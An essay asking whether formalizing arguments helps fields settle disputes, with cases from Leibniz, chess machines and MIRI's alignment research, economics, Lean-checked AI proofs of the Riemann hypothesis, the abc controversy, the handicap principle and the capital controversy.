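# Does formalizing arguments help a research field settle its disagreements?

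## What formalizing an argument means, and what counts as settling a dispute

Formalizing an argument means restating it so that its premises, its terms and each step to the conclusion are explicit. People who recommend this to a research field usually hope that two sides who have argued in words for years will agree once both can see the whole argument. Economics has a long record for judging that hope, because economists rewrote most of their theory in mathematics during the twentieth century. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, has a shorter record. Researchers there have tried to turn arguments about dangerous machines into theorems and probabilities.

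Formalization comes in degrees. The weakest form is a list of numbered premises in ordinary sentences, followed by a conclusion. A mathematical model is stricter. It represents part of the world with equations or rules, from which its author derives conclusions. A model contains assumptions, which are statements the author takes as given, and usually parameters, which are numbers that someone must choose or measure before the model can be used to calculate a result. For example, a model of a tax cut might assume that people work more when they keep more of their pay, with a parameter for how much more. The strictest form is a machine-checked proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step.

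A stricter form leaves less room for hidden gaps in the reasoning, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. A valid argument with a false premise can still have a false conclusion, no matter who or what has checked it.

### Leibniz's proposal, and his attempt

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the best-known statement of the hope that formalizing arguments can settle disputes. In *The True Method*, a short manuscript probably from 1677, he asked why mathematicians agree and metaphysicians do not, and answered that mathematicians have tests that take little effort. Someone who doubts that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 can cast out nines instead of counting out 365 piles of stones. He adds up the digits of each number until one digit remains, which gives 3 and 5 for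 the factors and 6 for the product. Since 3 times 5 is 15, which also reduces to 6, the product passes the test. The test uses only the symbols. Leibniz wanted symbols for all human thoughts, so that in any subject he could say to a doubter, "Let us calculate, sir." In another version of the idea, which Today in Science History reprints in an 1898 translation, two philosophers would have no more need to dispute than two accountants.

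He said the method would settle a question only as far as reasoning can settle it from the information given, and that this information has to come from experience. People who quote him tend to leave out this condition. Where the facts were insufficient, he expected the calculation to show what was most probable, or which experiment to do next.

Leibniz had already tried something of the kind. In 1668 and 1669, at twenty-two, he wrote some 350 pages to prove who should be the next king of Poland. Voisé (1967), in *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking*, went through the logic. Sixty propositions lead to the conclusion that the nobles should elect Philip Wilhelm of Neuburg, and Leibniz had that conclusion before he began, since he was writing to support Philip's candidacy. One proof is supposed to establish that the good of Poland and the good of its nobility coincide. The nobles control the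 votes in the Diet, and so the Diet; the Diet represents the republic, so the republic is in their power; its rights therefore pass to them, and its legal "person" along with the rights; and where two persons coincide, so do their interests. Voisé found a hole at the step about persons. It needs a further premise, that whoever has a person in his power becomes one with that person, and Leibniz omitted it. Voisé calls the premise dubious at the least. (Taken literally, it would make a jailer and his prisoner the same man.)

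Leibniz's book was printed late, after the nobles had chosen a different candidate, so nobody knows whether it would have persuaded them. Because the steps of his proof were numbered, a reader three centuries later could identify the missing one. But the numbering didn't prevent Leibniz from choosing his conclusion first and then constructing a proof for it.

### A chess machine in three premises

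A modern case for formalizing early comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, in its 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. Its example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that toured as a chess-playing machine, and argued that it must be a hoax. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, summarize Poe's reasoning, which fits into three premises:

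1. A machine can perform a task only if each step of the task follows of necessity from the step before.
2. In chess, no move follows of necessity from the position on the board.
3. Whatever is at work in the Turk plays chess.

Therefore whatever is at work in the Turk is not a mere machine.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of the three premises. The logic establishes only that, and it is useful only if the premises are easier to settle than the conclusion was, as they are here. The second premise follows from the rules of chess, and audiences had confirmed the third by watching the Turk play. That leaves the first premise as the crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

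Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made it possible to answer Poe's argument with a 1950 paper on programming a computer for chess. The method uses a tree of every legal move and reply, through to the end of every possible game, with each ending marked as a win, a loss or a draw. The machine works backwards from the endings, choosing the best branch on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the branch worst for the machine. Each step follows necessarily from the one before, and the procedure still picks a move. Poe had confused the rules of chess, which leave the player free, with the player's method of choosing, which can be as fixed as long division. His first premise was therefore false, although the Turk did have a man inside. Refuting a premise removes a reason for the conclusion but doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true.

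Nobody could run the full procedure, since Shannon estimated that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. MIRI counts forty-six years from his paper to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion. MIRI concludes that a person who could not say how to play chess even with unlimited computing power was not ready to write a practical program. Its researchers thought that alignment was still where chess had been in Poe's time. They noted that no one knew how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with diamond. Soares and Fallenstein set out to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. Researchers still look for such principles. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, organizes much of its work around a general conjecture that, for any network design, analysis of the mechanism can estimate average behaviour at least as well as random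 sampling can.

The chess story is weak evidence about disputes. Shannon had no living opponent to persuade in 1950; the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had built a machine that played a simple chess endgame almost forty years earlier. The essay's other precedents, including Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability, are all successful formalizations, so it offers no failures for comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI's Approach* also questioned whether unlimited computing power simplifies the alignment problem at all. A machine that can look arbitrarily far ahead must consider so many possible futures that no one could say which outcomes are good, so the idealized problem might be harder than the real one.

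### Settled, narrowed, moved, dropped

A dispute is *settled* when the sides agree. The best evidence is a written concession by someone who had something to lose by conceding, as when Paul Samuelson granted his critics' point about the theory of capital. Silence from the losing side is weaker evidence, and the winning side's claim of victory is hardly evidence.

A dispute is *narrowed* when the parties disagree about less. Two economists who once argued over whether a tariff raises prices may now agree that it does, but argue over whether it raises them by one per cent or five. Showing that a dispute has narrowed requires statements from before and after, preferably by the same people.

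A dispute has *moved* when the two sides now disagree about something else, typically a premise of a derivation they both accept. This can be progress. For example, "Can a machine play chess?" became "Can a fixed procedure choose among permitted moves?", which had an answer. But the premise may be as hard to settle as the conclusion was, in which case the two sides are still deadlocked, though they know more precisely what they disagree about.

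A dispute is *dropped* when people stop arguing without agreeing. This can be mistaken for settlement, because in both cases people stop publishing papers about it. But if each camp goes on using its own answer in its textbooks and later work, the dispute has been dropped.

A dispute that ended after someone published a proof may have ended because new data arrived or because one side retired. The best evidence of what ended the dispute comes from people who changed their minds and wrote down why.

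### How economics became mathematical

Economists date mathematical economics from 1838, when Augustin Cournot published his *Recherches* on the mathematical principles of the theory of wealth. Debreu (1983), in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, reports "rare unanimous agreement" in the profession on that date. The movement grew in the 1870s. In England, William Stanley Jevons argued that economics had to be mathematical because it dealt in quantities. At Lausanne, Léon Walras wrote down equations for all the markets of an economy at once. The economist Deirdre McCloskey quotes Walras's advice to "let them go their way" about colleagues who knew no mathematics and were sure that it could not help.

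Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the next generation, had trained as a mathematician, so his objections are harder to dismiss. *The tedious genius*, a Times Higher Education review of his letters, remarks that his criticism did not come from ignorance of mathematics. In a 1906 letter to the statistician Arthur Bowley, quoted in *Alfred Marshall on Mathematics in Economics*, he wrote that a good theorem about economic hypotheses was "very unlikely to be good economics". He told Bowley that his rules were to use mathematics as shorthand, translate the result into English, illustrate it with examples that matter in real life, and then burn the mathematics. If no examples turned up, the rule was to burn the English too, and he said he had often done so.

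In his postscript, Marshall complained that mathematicians liked to assume that a price is as likely to be multiplied by some number as divided by it. This does little harm for small changes. But with a multiplier of five, it means that a ten-shilling article is as likely to rise to fifty shillings as to fall to two, which he thought plainly false. He suspected that Jevons had missed this through "not thinking in English". So Marshall worried that notation can make an assumption harder to notice, the opposite of what Leibniz had expected.

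In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Samuelson wrote that Marshall's doubts about translating economics into mathematics should be reversed, because the waste lay in working over simple mathematical ideas in prose. Walras had counted his equations and his unknowns and found them equal, but that does not guarantee a solution (no numbers satisfy both *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* + *y* = 2). In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a solution does exist under stated assumptions, meaning that some list of prices balances supply and demand in every market at once.

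In a simplified version of the proof, any list of prices determines what everyone would buy and sell. A rule then raises the prices of goods in short supply relative to the rest, which gives a new list. If small changes in the original list never make the new list jump suddenly, a theorem from topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, nothing is in short supply. The proof gives no reason to think that an actual economy ever reaches them.

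Blaug (2003), in *The Formalist Revolution of the 1950s*, judged economics' turn to formalism in that decade as profound as the Keynesian revolution before the war. Debreu (1991), in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, reported that less than 3 percent of the refereed pages of the *American Economic Review* contained even rudimentary mathematics in 1940. By 1990 nearly 40 percent contained mathematics, and of a more elaborate kind. He also reported that the leading journals of mathematical economics together published fewer than 400 pages a year in 1943 and 1944, and more than 5,000 in 1977. These figures show how much more mathematics economists published, but not whether they came to agree more.

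### What the advocates promised and the critics denied

Debreu claimed smaller gains for formalization than Leibniz did. Stating a theory mathematically lets researchers search it efficiently for logical errors, so later researchers can build on earlier results with more confidence. Explicit assumptions show where a theory applies, so the mistake is visible when someone applies a theorem about many small competitors to a monopoly. He thought economists needed this discipline more than physicists did. Physicists can tolerate some loose reasoning because experiments will reveal the mistakes, but economists lack a secure experimental base and must avoid contradictions, since any statement follows from a contradiction. He did not promise in the address that economists would come to agree about the economy, and he treated ideology as a strain on the profession separate from the quarrel over method.

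The critics mostly objected to how the logic was used, not to the logic itself. McCloskey insists that she is not against mathematics or theory. She objects to existence theorems, which prove that something, such as a set of balancing prices, exists but don't indicate how large any effect is. Such theorems, she says, "have had no results". She argues that a theorist who alters the assumptions a little can usually prove a different conclusion, and without magnitudes nobody can tell which theorem describes the world. The sociologist Kieran Healy made a related point by listing what Arrow and Debreu's result requires, which in a critic's wording is perfectly rational individuals, trades that all happen at once, and perfect information about every market. Quiggin (2003), on the other side of that exchange in *Kieran Healy responds to my limited defence of existence theorems*, had pointed out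 that an existence theorem is the reverse of an impossibility theorem. That seems right, and it identifies a dispute that such a theorem can settle. If someone claims that no prices could ever balance all markets, even under ideal conditions, Arrow and Debreu have refuted the claim, though few people were making it.

Blaug complained more broadly that in modern economics "analytical rigour is everything and practical relevance is nothing", a出 passage that Hodgson (2006) quotes with approval in *On the Problem of Formalism in Economics*. Paul Romer later made a different charge, that some colleagues let their words stop matching their equations. Hodgson shares Blaug's diagnosis, but he blames how little effort economists spend on saying what their models mean, not the mathematics. He points out that Thomas Schelling's model of housing is wildly unrealistic but still shows that a slight preference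 for neighbours of one's own group can be enough to produce segregated districts. Segregation alone is therefore not proof of bigotry, though it takes evidence to say what happened in any real city. Hodgson also doubts that less formalism would help, since sociologists use few formal models apart from statistics and, in his view, their discipline is in severe disorder over its most basic presuppositions.

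None of these critics disputes that mathematics can expose bad reasoning, and Debreu thought there had been a lot of it to expose. He said that few articles in the two main journals of mathematical economics in the late 1930s would survive if their mathematics had to stand without the economic interpretation, though he gave no examples.

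## Checking whether a conclusion follows

Debreu complained about articles whose conclusions did not follow from their premises. Formalization is better at finding that fault than at anything else. Two people can disagree about every premise of an argument and still agree on whether it is valid. Formalization can also show whether an idea stated only in words is consistent, because a single model in which the idea works is enough to refute the claim that it cannot work.

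### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. In Lean, a number *a* is even if there is some number *r* with *a* = *r* + *r*. If *b* = *s* + *s* is also even, a proof that their sum is even must show that *a* + *b* = *t* + *t* for some number *t*. The proof uses *t* = *r* + *s* and rearranges (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) into (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*) in small steps, each an instance of a known law of addition. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rule it relies on, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't fit. Mathematicians rarely write out every step themselves, and instead type short commands that other parts of Lean expand into the full proof. The kernel checks the result, so a mistake in the expansion can't produce a false theorem.

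The kernel's check is close to what Leibniz wanted, a test that uses only the symbols. It is stricter than casting out nines, which misses swapped digits and so accepts 621,105 in place of the correct 612,105. The kernel accepts a false step only if it has a bug. Lean's kernel has had one, as the number theorist Kevin Buzzard mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For important results, people therefore run the proof through several kernels written by different programmers.

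Buzzard's post is a guide to what "checked in Lean" means when an AI wrote the code. He recommends four questions. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not a different one? And is the proof valid? Even compiling can be hard. When Anthropic asked him to look at its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. (Buzzard had been writing his own formal proof of the theorem. He announced that he had lost the race in Xena's *FLT* (2026).)

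### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released with a four-page note and no paper.

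Referees would normally have needed months or years to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By comparison, referees found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he took about a year to repair it. The 2026 paper goes through Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have altered it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved. Several proof-checking kernels then checked an exported copy of the proof, which was inert in case someone had hidden malicious code in the original. Two of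 these kernels have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

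People could be sure the proof was right without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, or even understanding the proof. The question of whether it was correct could hardly have been settled faster. But number theorists already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis was, and nobody in the field disputes the axioms. Researchers who argue about tariffs or dangerous machines lack both an agreed statement of the question and undisputed axioms.

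### The abc dispute

Mathematicians can also argue for years about a proof that no one has put into a form a machine can check. The abc conjecture dates from 1985 and concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. For 3 + 4 = 7, the product is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where it is only 2 × 3 = 6. According to the conjecture, raising the product to any fixed power above 1, even 1.001, leaves only finitely many exceptions.

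In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in four long papers that build a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Few people could follow the proof. Scholze and Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto in March 2018, and concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

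They located the problem at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Without its elaborate definitions, the argument there concerns a quantity *h*, which the proof has to bound, and a quantity *d*, which is supposed to bound it. Mochizuki's inequality is then roughly

−*h* ≤ the average of (*j*·*d* − *j*²·*h*) over *j* = 1, 2, …, *n*.

When *n* = 3, the average of *j* is 2 and the average of *j*² is 14/3, so −*h* ≤ 2*d* − (14/3)*h*, which rearranges to *h* ≤ (6/11)*d*. The abc conjecture follows from bounds of this kind. Scholze and Stix argued that Mochizuki's reasoning supports the inequality only without the factor *j*². In that case −*h* ≤ 2*d* − *h*, and the two *h*'s cancel, leaving the undisputed inequality 0 ≤ 2*d*, which doesn't bound *h*.

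Whether the factor belongs there depends on how one treats the theory's many copies of the same mathematical objects. Mochizuki keeps the copies distinct, while Scholze and Stix identified them with one another. They admitted that a reader might accuse them of stripping out the interesting mathematics, but wrote that Mochizuki could not convince them during the week that the simplification was not allowed. Scholze and Stix had accused Mochizuki of leaving out a proof, and he made the same charge against them in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (Mochizuki, 2018), writing that they had made strong negative claims without rigorous proofs.

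The dispute has since gained a third side. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, holds that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that Scholze and Stix's objection is also wrong, and that Joshi's own work supplies what is missing. In 2020 a journal at Mochizuki's institute accepted the IUT papers. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, but the journal said he took no part in reviewing them. Acceptance changed few minds. In *Latest on abc*, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit reports that Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who spent years trying to verify the proof, thought opinion had barely moved since 2018. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by someone who visited Mochizuki several times, went to the conferences, and came to agree with Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms.

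In a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, the mathematician Timothy Chow considered whether Lean could settle the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. If the proof is correct, anyone who understands both it and Lean can formalize it, and a checked proof of abc would end the main argument at once. But if the proof has a gap that Mochizuki doesn't acknowledge, he can always blame a failed formalization on the people who attempted it, or on Lean. Only a formal disproof of the abc conjecture could refute him, and Chow thought nobody expects one. A critic might hope to refute Corollary 3.12 directly, but would need a formal statement of it that Mochizuki accepts as his own, and a large part of the quarrel is about what his statements mean.

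Chow saw no sign at the time that Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the proof, but Mochizuki's group has since started formalizing it. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki 2026), a progress report from April, sets out five stages, beginning with the step to Corollary 3.12. The group was then early in the first stage, and its "skeletal" code was not ready for release. Mochizuki values Lean more as a means of communication than as a check. He thinks that the logic of the disputed step is simple and that a machine-readable record would protect it from misreading.

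A more neutral group, Project LANA, is also working on it. ZEN University in Japan announced the project in March 2026, with partners in the Netherlands and Canada. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project's members suspended judgment in their July report on whether Mochizuki has a proof. Many of them still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, and they did not know whether the fault lay in the mathematics or in their own understanding. Scholze and Stix objected to the same step. The dispute has therefore narrowed a little, since all three groups are looking at one implication, but they don't agree about it. Lean can't resolve this for them yet, because someone must first understand the step well enough to write it down.

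In early December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and solved several other famous problems. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that the Lean files released so far contain only the statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. Alpöge said that the proofs would be out soon. Once they are, proof checkers can check the abc proof as they did the one for Riemann, and the truth of the conjecture will be settled. That won't settle whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012. By Chow's reasoning, even if the conjecture is true, the IUT papers could contain a proof that their critics have failed to grasp. Most mathematicians would probably just drop that dispute.

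### What a checked proof leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement anyone had in mind. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone trying to prove it would discover this mistake, but trying to prove a statement would not reveal a mistake that made it too easy to prove.

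Longer statements are harder to read. Buzzard reports that in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed just to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines. He had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 formalized results does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed so.

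The same difficulty took up much of the effort over OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The task was to show that the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the result. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, and the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a little too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers needed to know the physics to see this weakness. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

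A valid proof of the right statement may still not help readers understand why the statement is true. Within two days of Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so a reader has to consult the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describe a similar problem in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). They write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and they now require each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

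Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. Checking the proof did nothing to resolve that complaint, because a kernel has no record of who thought of an idea first. Alpöge himself raised the question of credit for some of the December results, writing that he was certain Scholze and collaborators "were there first".

### Two models of the peacock's tail

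Biologists have no agreed list of axioms, and one of their disputes shows how two valid derivations can support opposite conclusions. A long tail makes a peacock easier to catch, yet peahens prefer it. In *Mate Selection* (1975), the Israeli ornithologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the tail is attractive because it is a burden. He reasoned that a male who has survived despite it must be strong in other ways, so a hen who prefers long tails finds a fitter father for her chicks. He called such a trait a handicap. Many biologists thought the idea absurd. Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic males should evolve to have one leg and one eye, and Zahavi replied that some of Israel's best generals had only one eye. Zahavi had made his case in words, without equations.

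John Maynard Smith tested the handicap principle with a model in *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle* (1976). The model has three genes: one gives males the handicap, one makes females prefer it, and one affects survival in general. He assumed that a male with the handicap gene grows the handicap whatever his condition. Handicapped males who survive then have better genes on average, but they also pass the handicap on to their sons, and the good genes generally do not make up for the handicap. For more than a decade, most theorists regarded the principle as unworkable.

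Zahavi answered in 1977 that males adjust the handicap to what they can bear. Alan Grafen built this into a model in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In the model, a male of true quality *q* chooses a level of advertising *a*, and females judge him to have quality *p*. Grafen assumed that advertising more lowers a male's fitness and that being judged better raises it. He also assumed that a better male needs a smaller improvement in *p* to make up for a small increase in *a*. From these assumptions he derived a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly.

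For example, suppose that a male gains 10 units of fitness if females think he is strong, and that growing a long tail reduces a strong male's fitness by 4 units and a weak male's by 12. A strong male would gain 6 units overall by growing the tail, while a weak male would lose 2. Only strong males therefore grow long tails, and females are right to prefer them. If the tail reduced both males' fitness by 4 units, both would grow it, and females could learn nothing from it.

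Both men's conclusions followed from their assumptions. They disagreed about whether a male's condition affects how much of a handicap he grows, and nobody had seen how much depended on this while the argument was in words. Grafen's model refuted the claim that a costly signal of quality could never evolve. Dawkins conceded in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, before Grafen's papers had appeared. He added a note that Zahavi's theory now looked much more plausible, and reported Grafen's claim to have translated Zahavi's own idea directly into mathematics.

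Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó deny that the translation was faithful. In *The Handicap Principle* (2020) they argue that for Zahavi the waste itself kept signals honest, whereas in Grafen's model signals are honest because they harm weak males more than strong ones. Changing one number in the example illustrates their point. Suppose the tail takes nothing from the strong male's fitness and still takes 12 from the weak male's. Only strong males grow long tails, as before, but now the tail does not harm any male that has one. Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom had made the general argument in 2001 that a signal need not harm honest signallers as long as cheating would do the cheater serious harm. Signals harm even honest males in Grafen's model because he assumed at the outset that advertising lowers every male's fitness.

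Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should give up the handicap principle. They dispute what Grafen's model represents. So formalizing Zahavi's idea settled whether honest signals of this general kind can evolve. The dispute moved to whether these are the signals Zahavi had described, and his 1975 paper is too imprecise to settle that.

### The idea economists could not model

Theorists kept debating Zahavi's idea, but Paul Krugman has described a case in which economists stopped paying attention to an idea because they had no model for it. Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for models of trade and the location of industry, tells the story in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* (1994) and in the lectures *Development, Geography, and Economic Theory* (1995).

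In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a shoe factory. They would spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory might fail for lack of customers. If a million workers went into many industries at once, they would buy one another's products, and all the factories might succeed. Economists call this the "big push". The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that the cost per unit falls as a factory produces more. Without increasing returns, an investor could start with a tiny factory and would not need a large market.

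Economists in the 1950s couldn't handle increasing returns. Their standard models had many firms, each too small to affect the price, but under increasing returns the biggest firm has the lowest costs and drives out the others. Albert Hirschman, another leading development theorist, preferred to work without formal models. In Krugman's judgment, he led his followers into the wilderness, where they perished. Economists had no manageable model of a whole economy with increasing returns until Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published one in 1977. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published models of the big push in 1989.

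One of their versions, worked through here with invented numbers, shows how modernizing can be profitable if every industry does it but not if one does it alone. An economy makes many goods, with 10 workers for each. By the traditional method, a worker makes one unit, which sells for 1 and pays him a wage of 1. A modern factory needs 2 workers before it produces anything, and then half a worker for each unit. It must pay a wage of 1.5 to attract people, and it can't charge more than 1, because buyers would go back to traditional producers. If a single industry modernizes, its customers are no richer than before, so it still sells about 10 units. It needs 2 + 5 = 7 workers, who cost 10.5, so it loses money. If every industry modernizes, each has 10 workers. Two meet the fixed requirement and the other 8 make 16 units. Wages come to 15 and profit to 1, which together are exactly enough to buy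 the output.

The model also shows that increasing returns are not enough for the story without a wage premium, a condition that is easy to miss in the prose. If the factory wage is 1 instead of 1.5, the lone factory sells 10 units at a cost of 7 and makes a profit, so it doesn't need the others. With no premium, a factory in this model can profit alone whenever all of them could profit together. Rosenstein-Rodan included a counterpart to the premium, farm workers who had been earning next to nothing, but he didn't single it out as essential.

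Krugman believes that economists were right to want models, but he admits that they lost something by demanding them. He compares this to the history of European maps of Africa. Early mapmakers filled the interior with travellers' reports, some accurate and some fantastic. As standards rose, later mapmakers drew the coast more precisely and removed whatever they couldn't confirm inland, until the interior was blank. For a time, better technique left Europeans knowing less about the interior than they once had. Krugman thinks something similar happened in economics between the 1940s and the 1970s, when economists came to understand some subjects much better but stopped studying those their methods couldn't yet handle.

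Krugman is not neutral here, since he made his name with models of increasing returns. Another possible explanation for the early theory's decline is that economists may have lost interest because many governments had tried planned industrialization by the 1970s, often with poor results. The later models don't show which explanation is right. They show that a country could be stuck in poverty for the reason Rosenstein-Rodan gave, but not whether any country ever was.

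## The capital controversy: a result both sides accepted

Economists neglected Rosenstein-Rodan's idea because they had no model of it. In the capital controversy, which ran from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, they had models and proofs, and the losing side admitted in print that the proofs were right. Most economists later went back to using the equation the proofs had undermined. The episode is the closest economics has to a test case for formalization, because both sides used the same mathematics and published in the same journals.

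The critics, led by Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, mostly worked or had studied at Cambridge, England. Their main opponents, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, worked at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They defended neoclassical theory, the mainstream view that prices, including wages and interest, reflect scarcity.

### What is K measured in?

The dispute began over the aggregate production function, *Q* = *f*(*L*, *K*), which relates a whole economy's output *Q* to its labour *L* and its capital *K*. Capital here means machines, buildings and stocks of materials. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of capital its marginal product, and they usually assume that it falls as *K* grows while *L* stays fixed. Competing firms keep borrowing to buy capital until its marginal product has fallen to the interest rate. A country with plenty of capital should therefore have low interest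 rates.

Samuelson called the theory's main claims "parables", and Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, list three:

1. The marginal product of capital determines the interest rate.
2. A lower interest rate goes with more capital, and with higher consumption per person that the economy can sustain.
3. The division of income between workers and owners of capital depends on how scarce labour and capital are, and on what each adds to output.

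The third parable mattered politically. John Bates Clark, an early proponent, wrote in 1891 that a social class gets "under natural law, what it contributes" to output. Robinson thought capitalists received profits because the law let them claim a share of output.

In a 1953 paper, Robinson complained that economists teach students to measure *L* in hours of work, then hurry on in the hope that they will forget to ask about the units of *K*, so that students become professors before they ask. Harcourt (2014), in *On the Cambridge, England, critique of the marginal productivity theory of distribution*, traces the puzzle about measuring capital in the production function to a 1931 article by Dennis Robertson. Economists measure the marginal product of labour by adding a worker while holding capital constant. Robertson asked what this means when a tenth man joins a gang of nine whose capital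 is nine spades, and whether the men would then have ten worse spades, or nine spades and a bucket for the tenth man to fetch beer.

The obvious way to add up spades, ovens and ships is by their value in money, which depends on the interest rate. A machine that earns £100 a year for ever is worth £2,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent and £1,000 at 10 per cent. Its cost of production also depends on the interest rate, because the machine took time to build and the cost includes interest on the wages paid along the way. So an economist needs the interest rate to calculate *K*, although *K* was supposed to explain the interest rate.

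Two unknowns can depend on each other and still have a solution, as in simultaneous equations, so this kind of circularity is not always fatal. But the parables also require that the value of capital always move in the opposite direction to the interest rate.

### Two ways to make champagne

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, showed with a small example that it need not. Technique *a* uses 7 units of labour to make brandy, which turns into champagne one period later. The firm pays all the wages two periods before it has anything to sell. Technique *b* uses 2 units of labour to make grape juice, which ripens into wine, and then 6 more units to shake the wine into champagne. The firm pays for the first 2 units three periods before the sale, and for the other 6 one period before. Grapes are free. If a unit of labour costs 1 and the interest rate per period is *r*, the costs are

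*a*: 7(1 + *r*)²

*b*: 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*)

If *x* stands for 1 + *r*, the two techniques cost the same when 7*x*² = 2*x*³ + 6*x*. Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives 2*x*² − 7*x* + 6 = 0, or (2*x* − 3)(*x* − 2) = 0. So *x* is 1.5 or 2, which corresponds to an interest rate of 50 or 100 per cent.

| Interest rate per period | Cost of *a* | Cost of *b* | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | *a* |
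| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | *b* |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | *a* |

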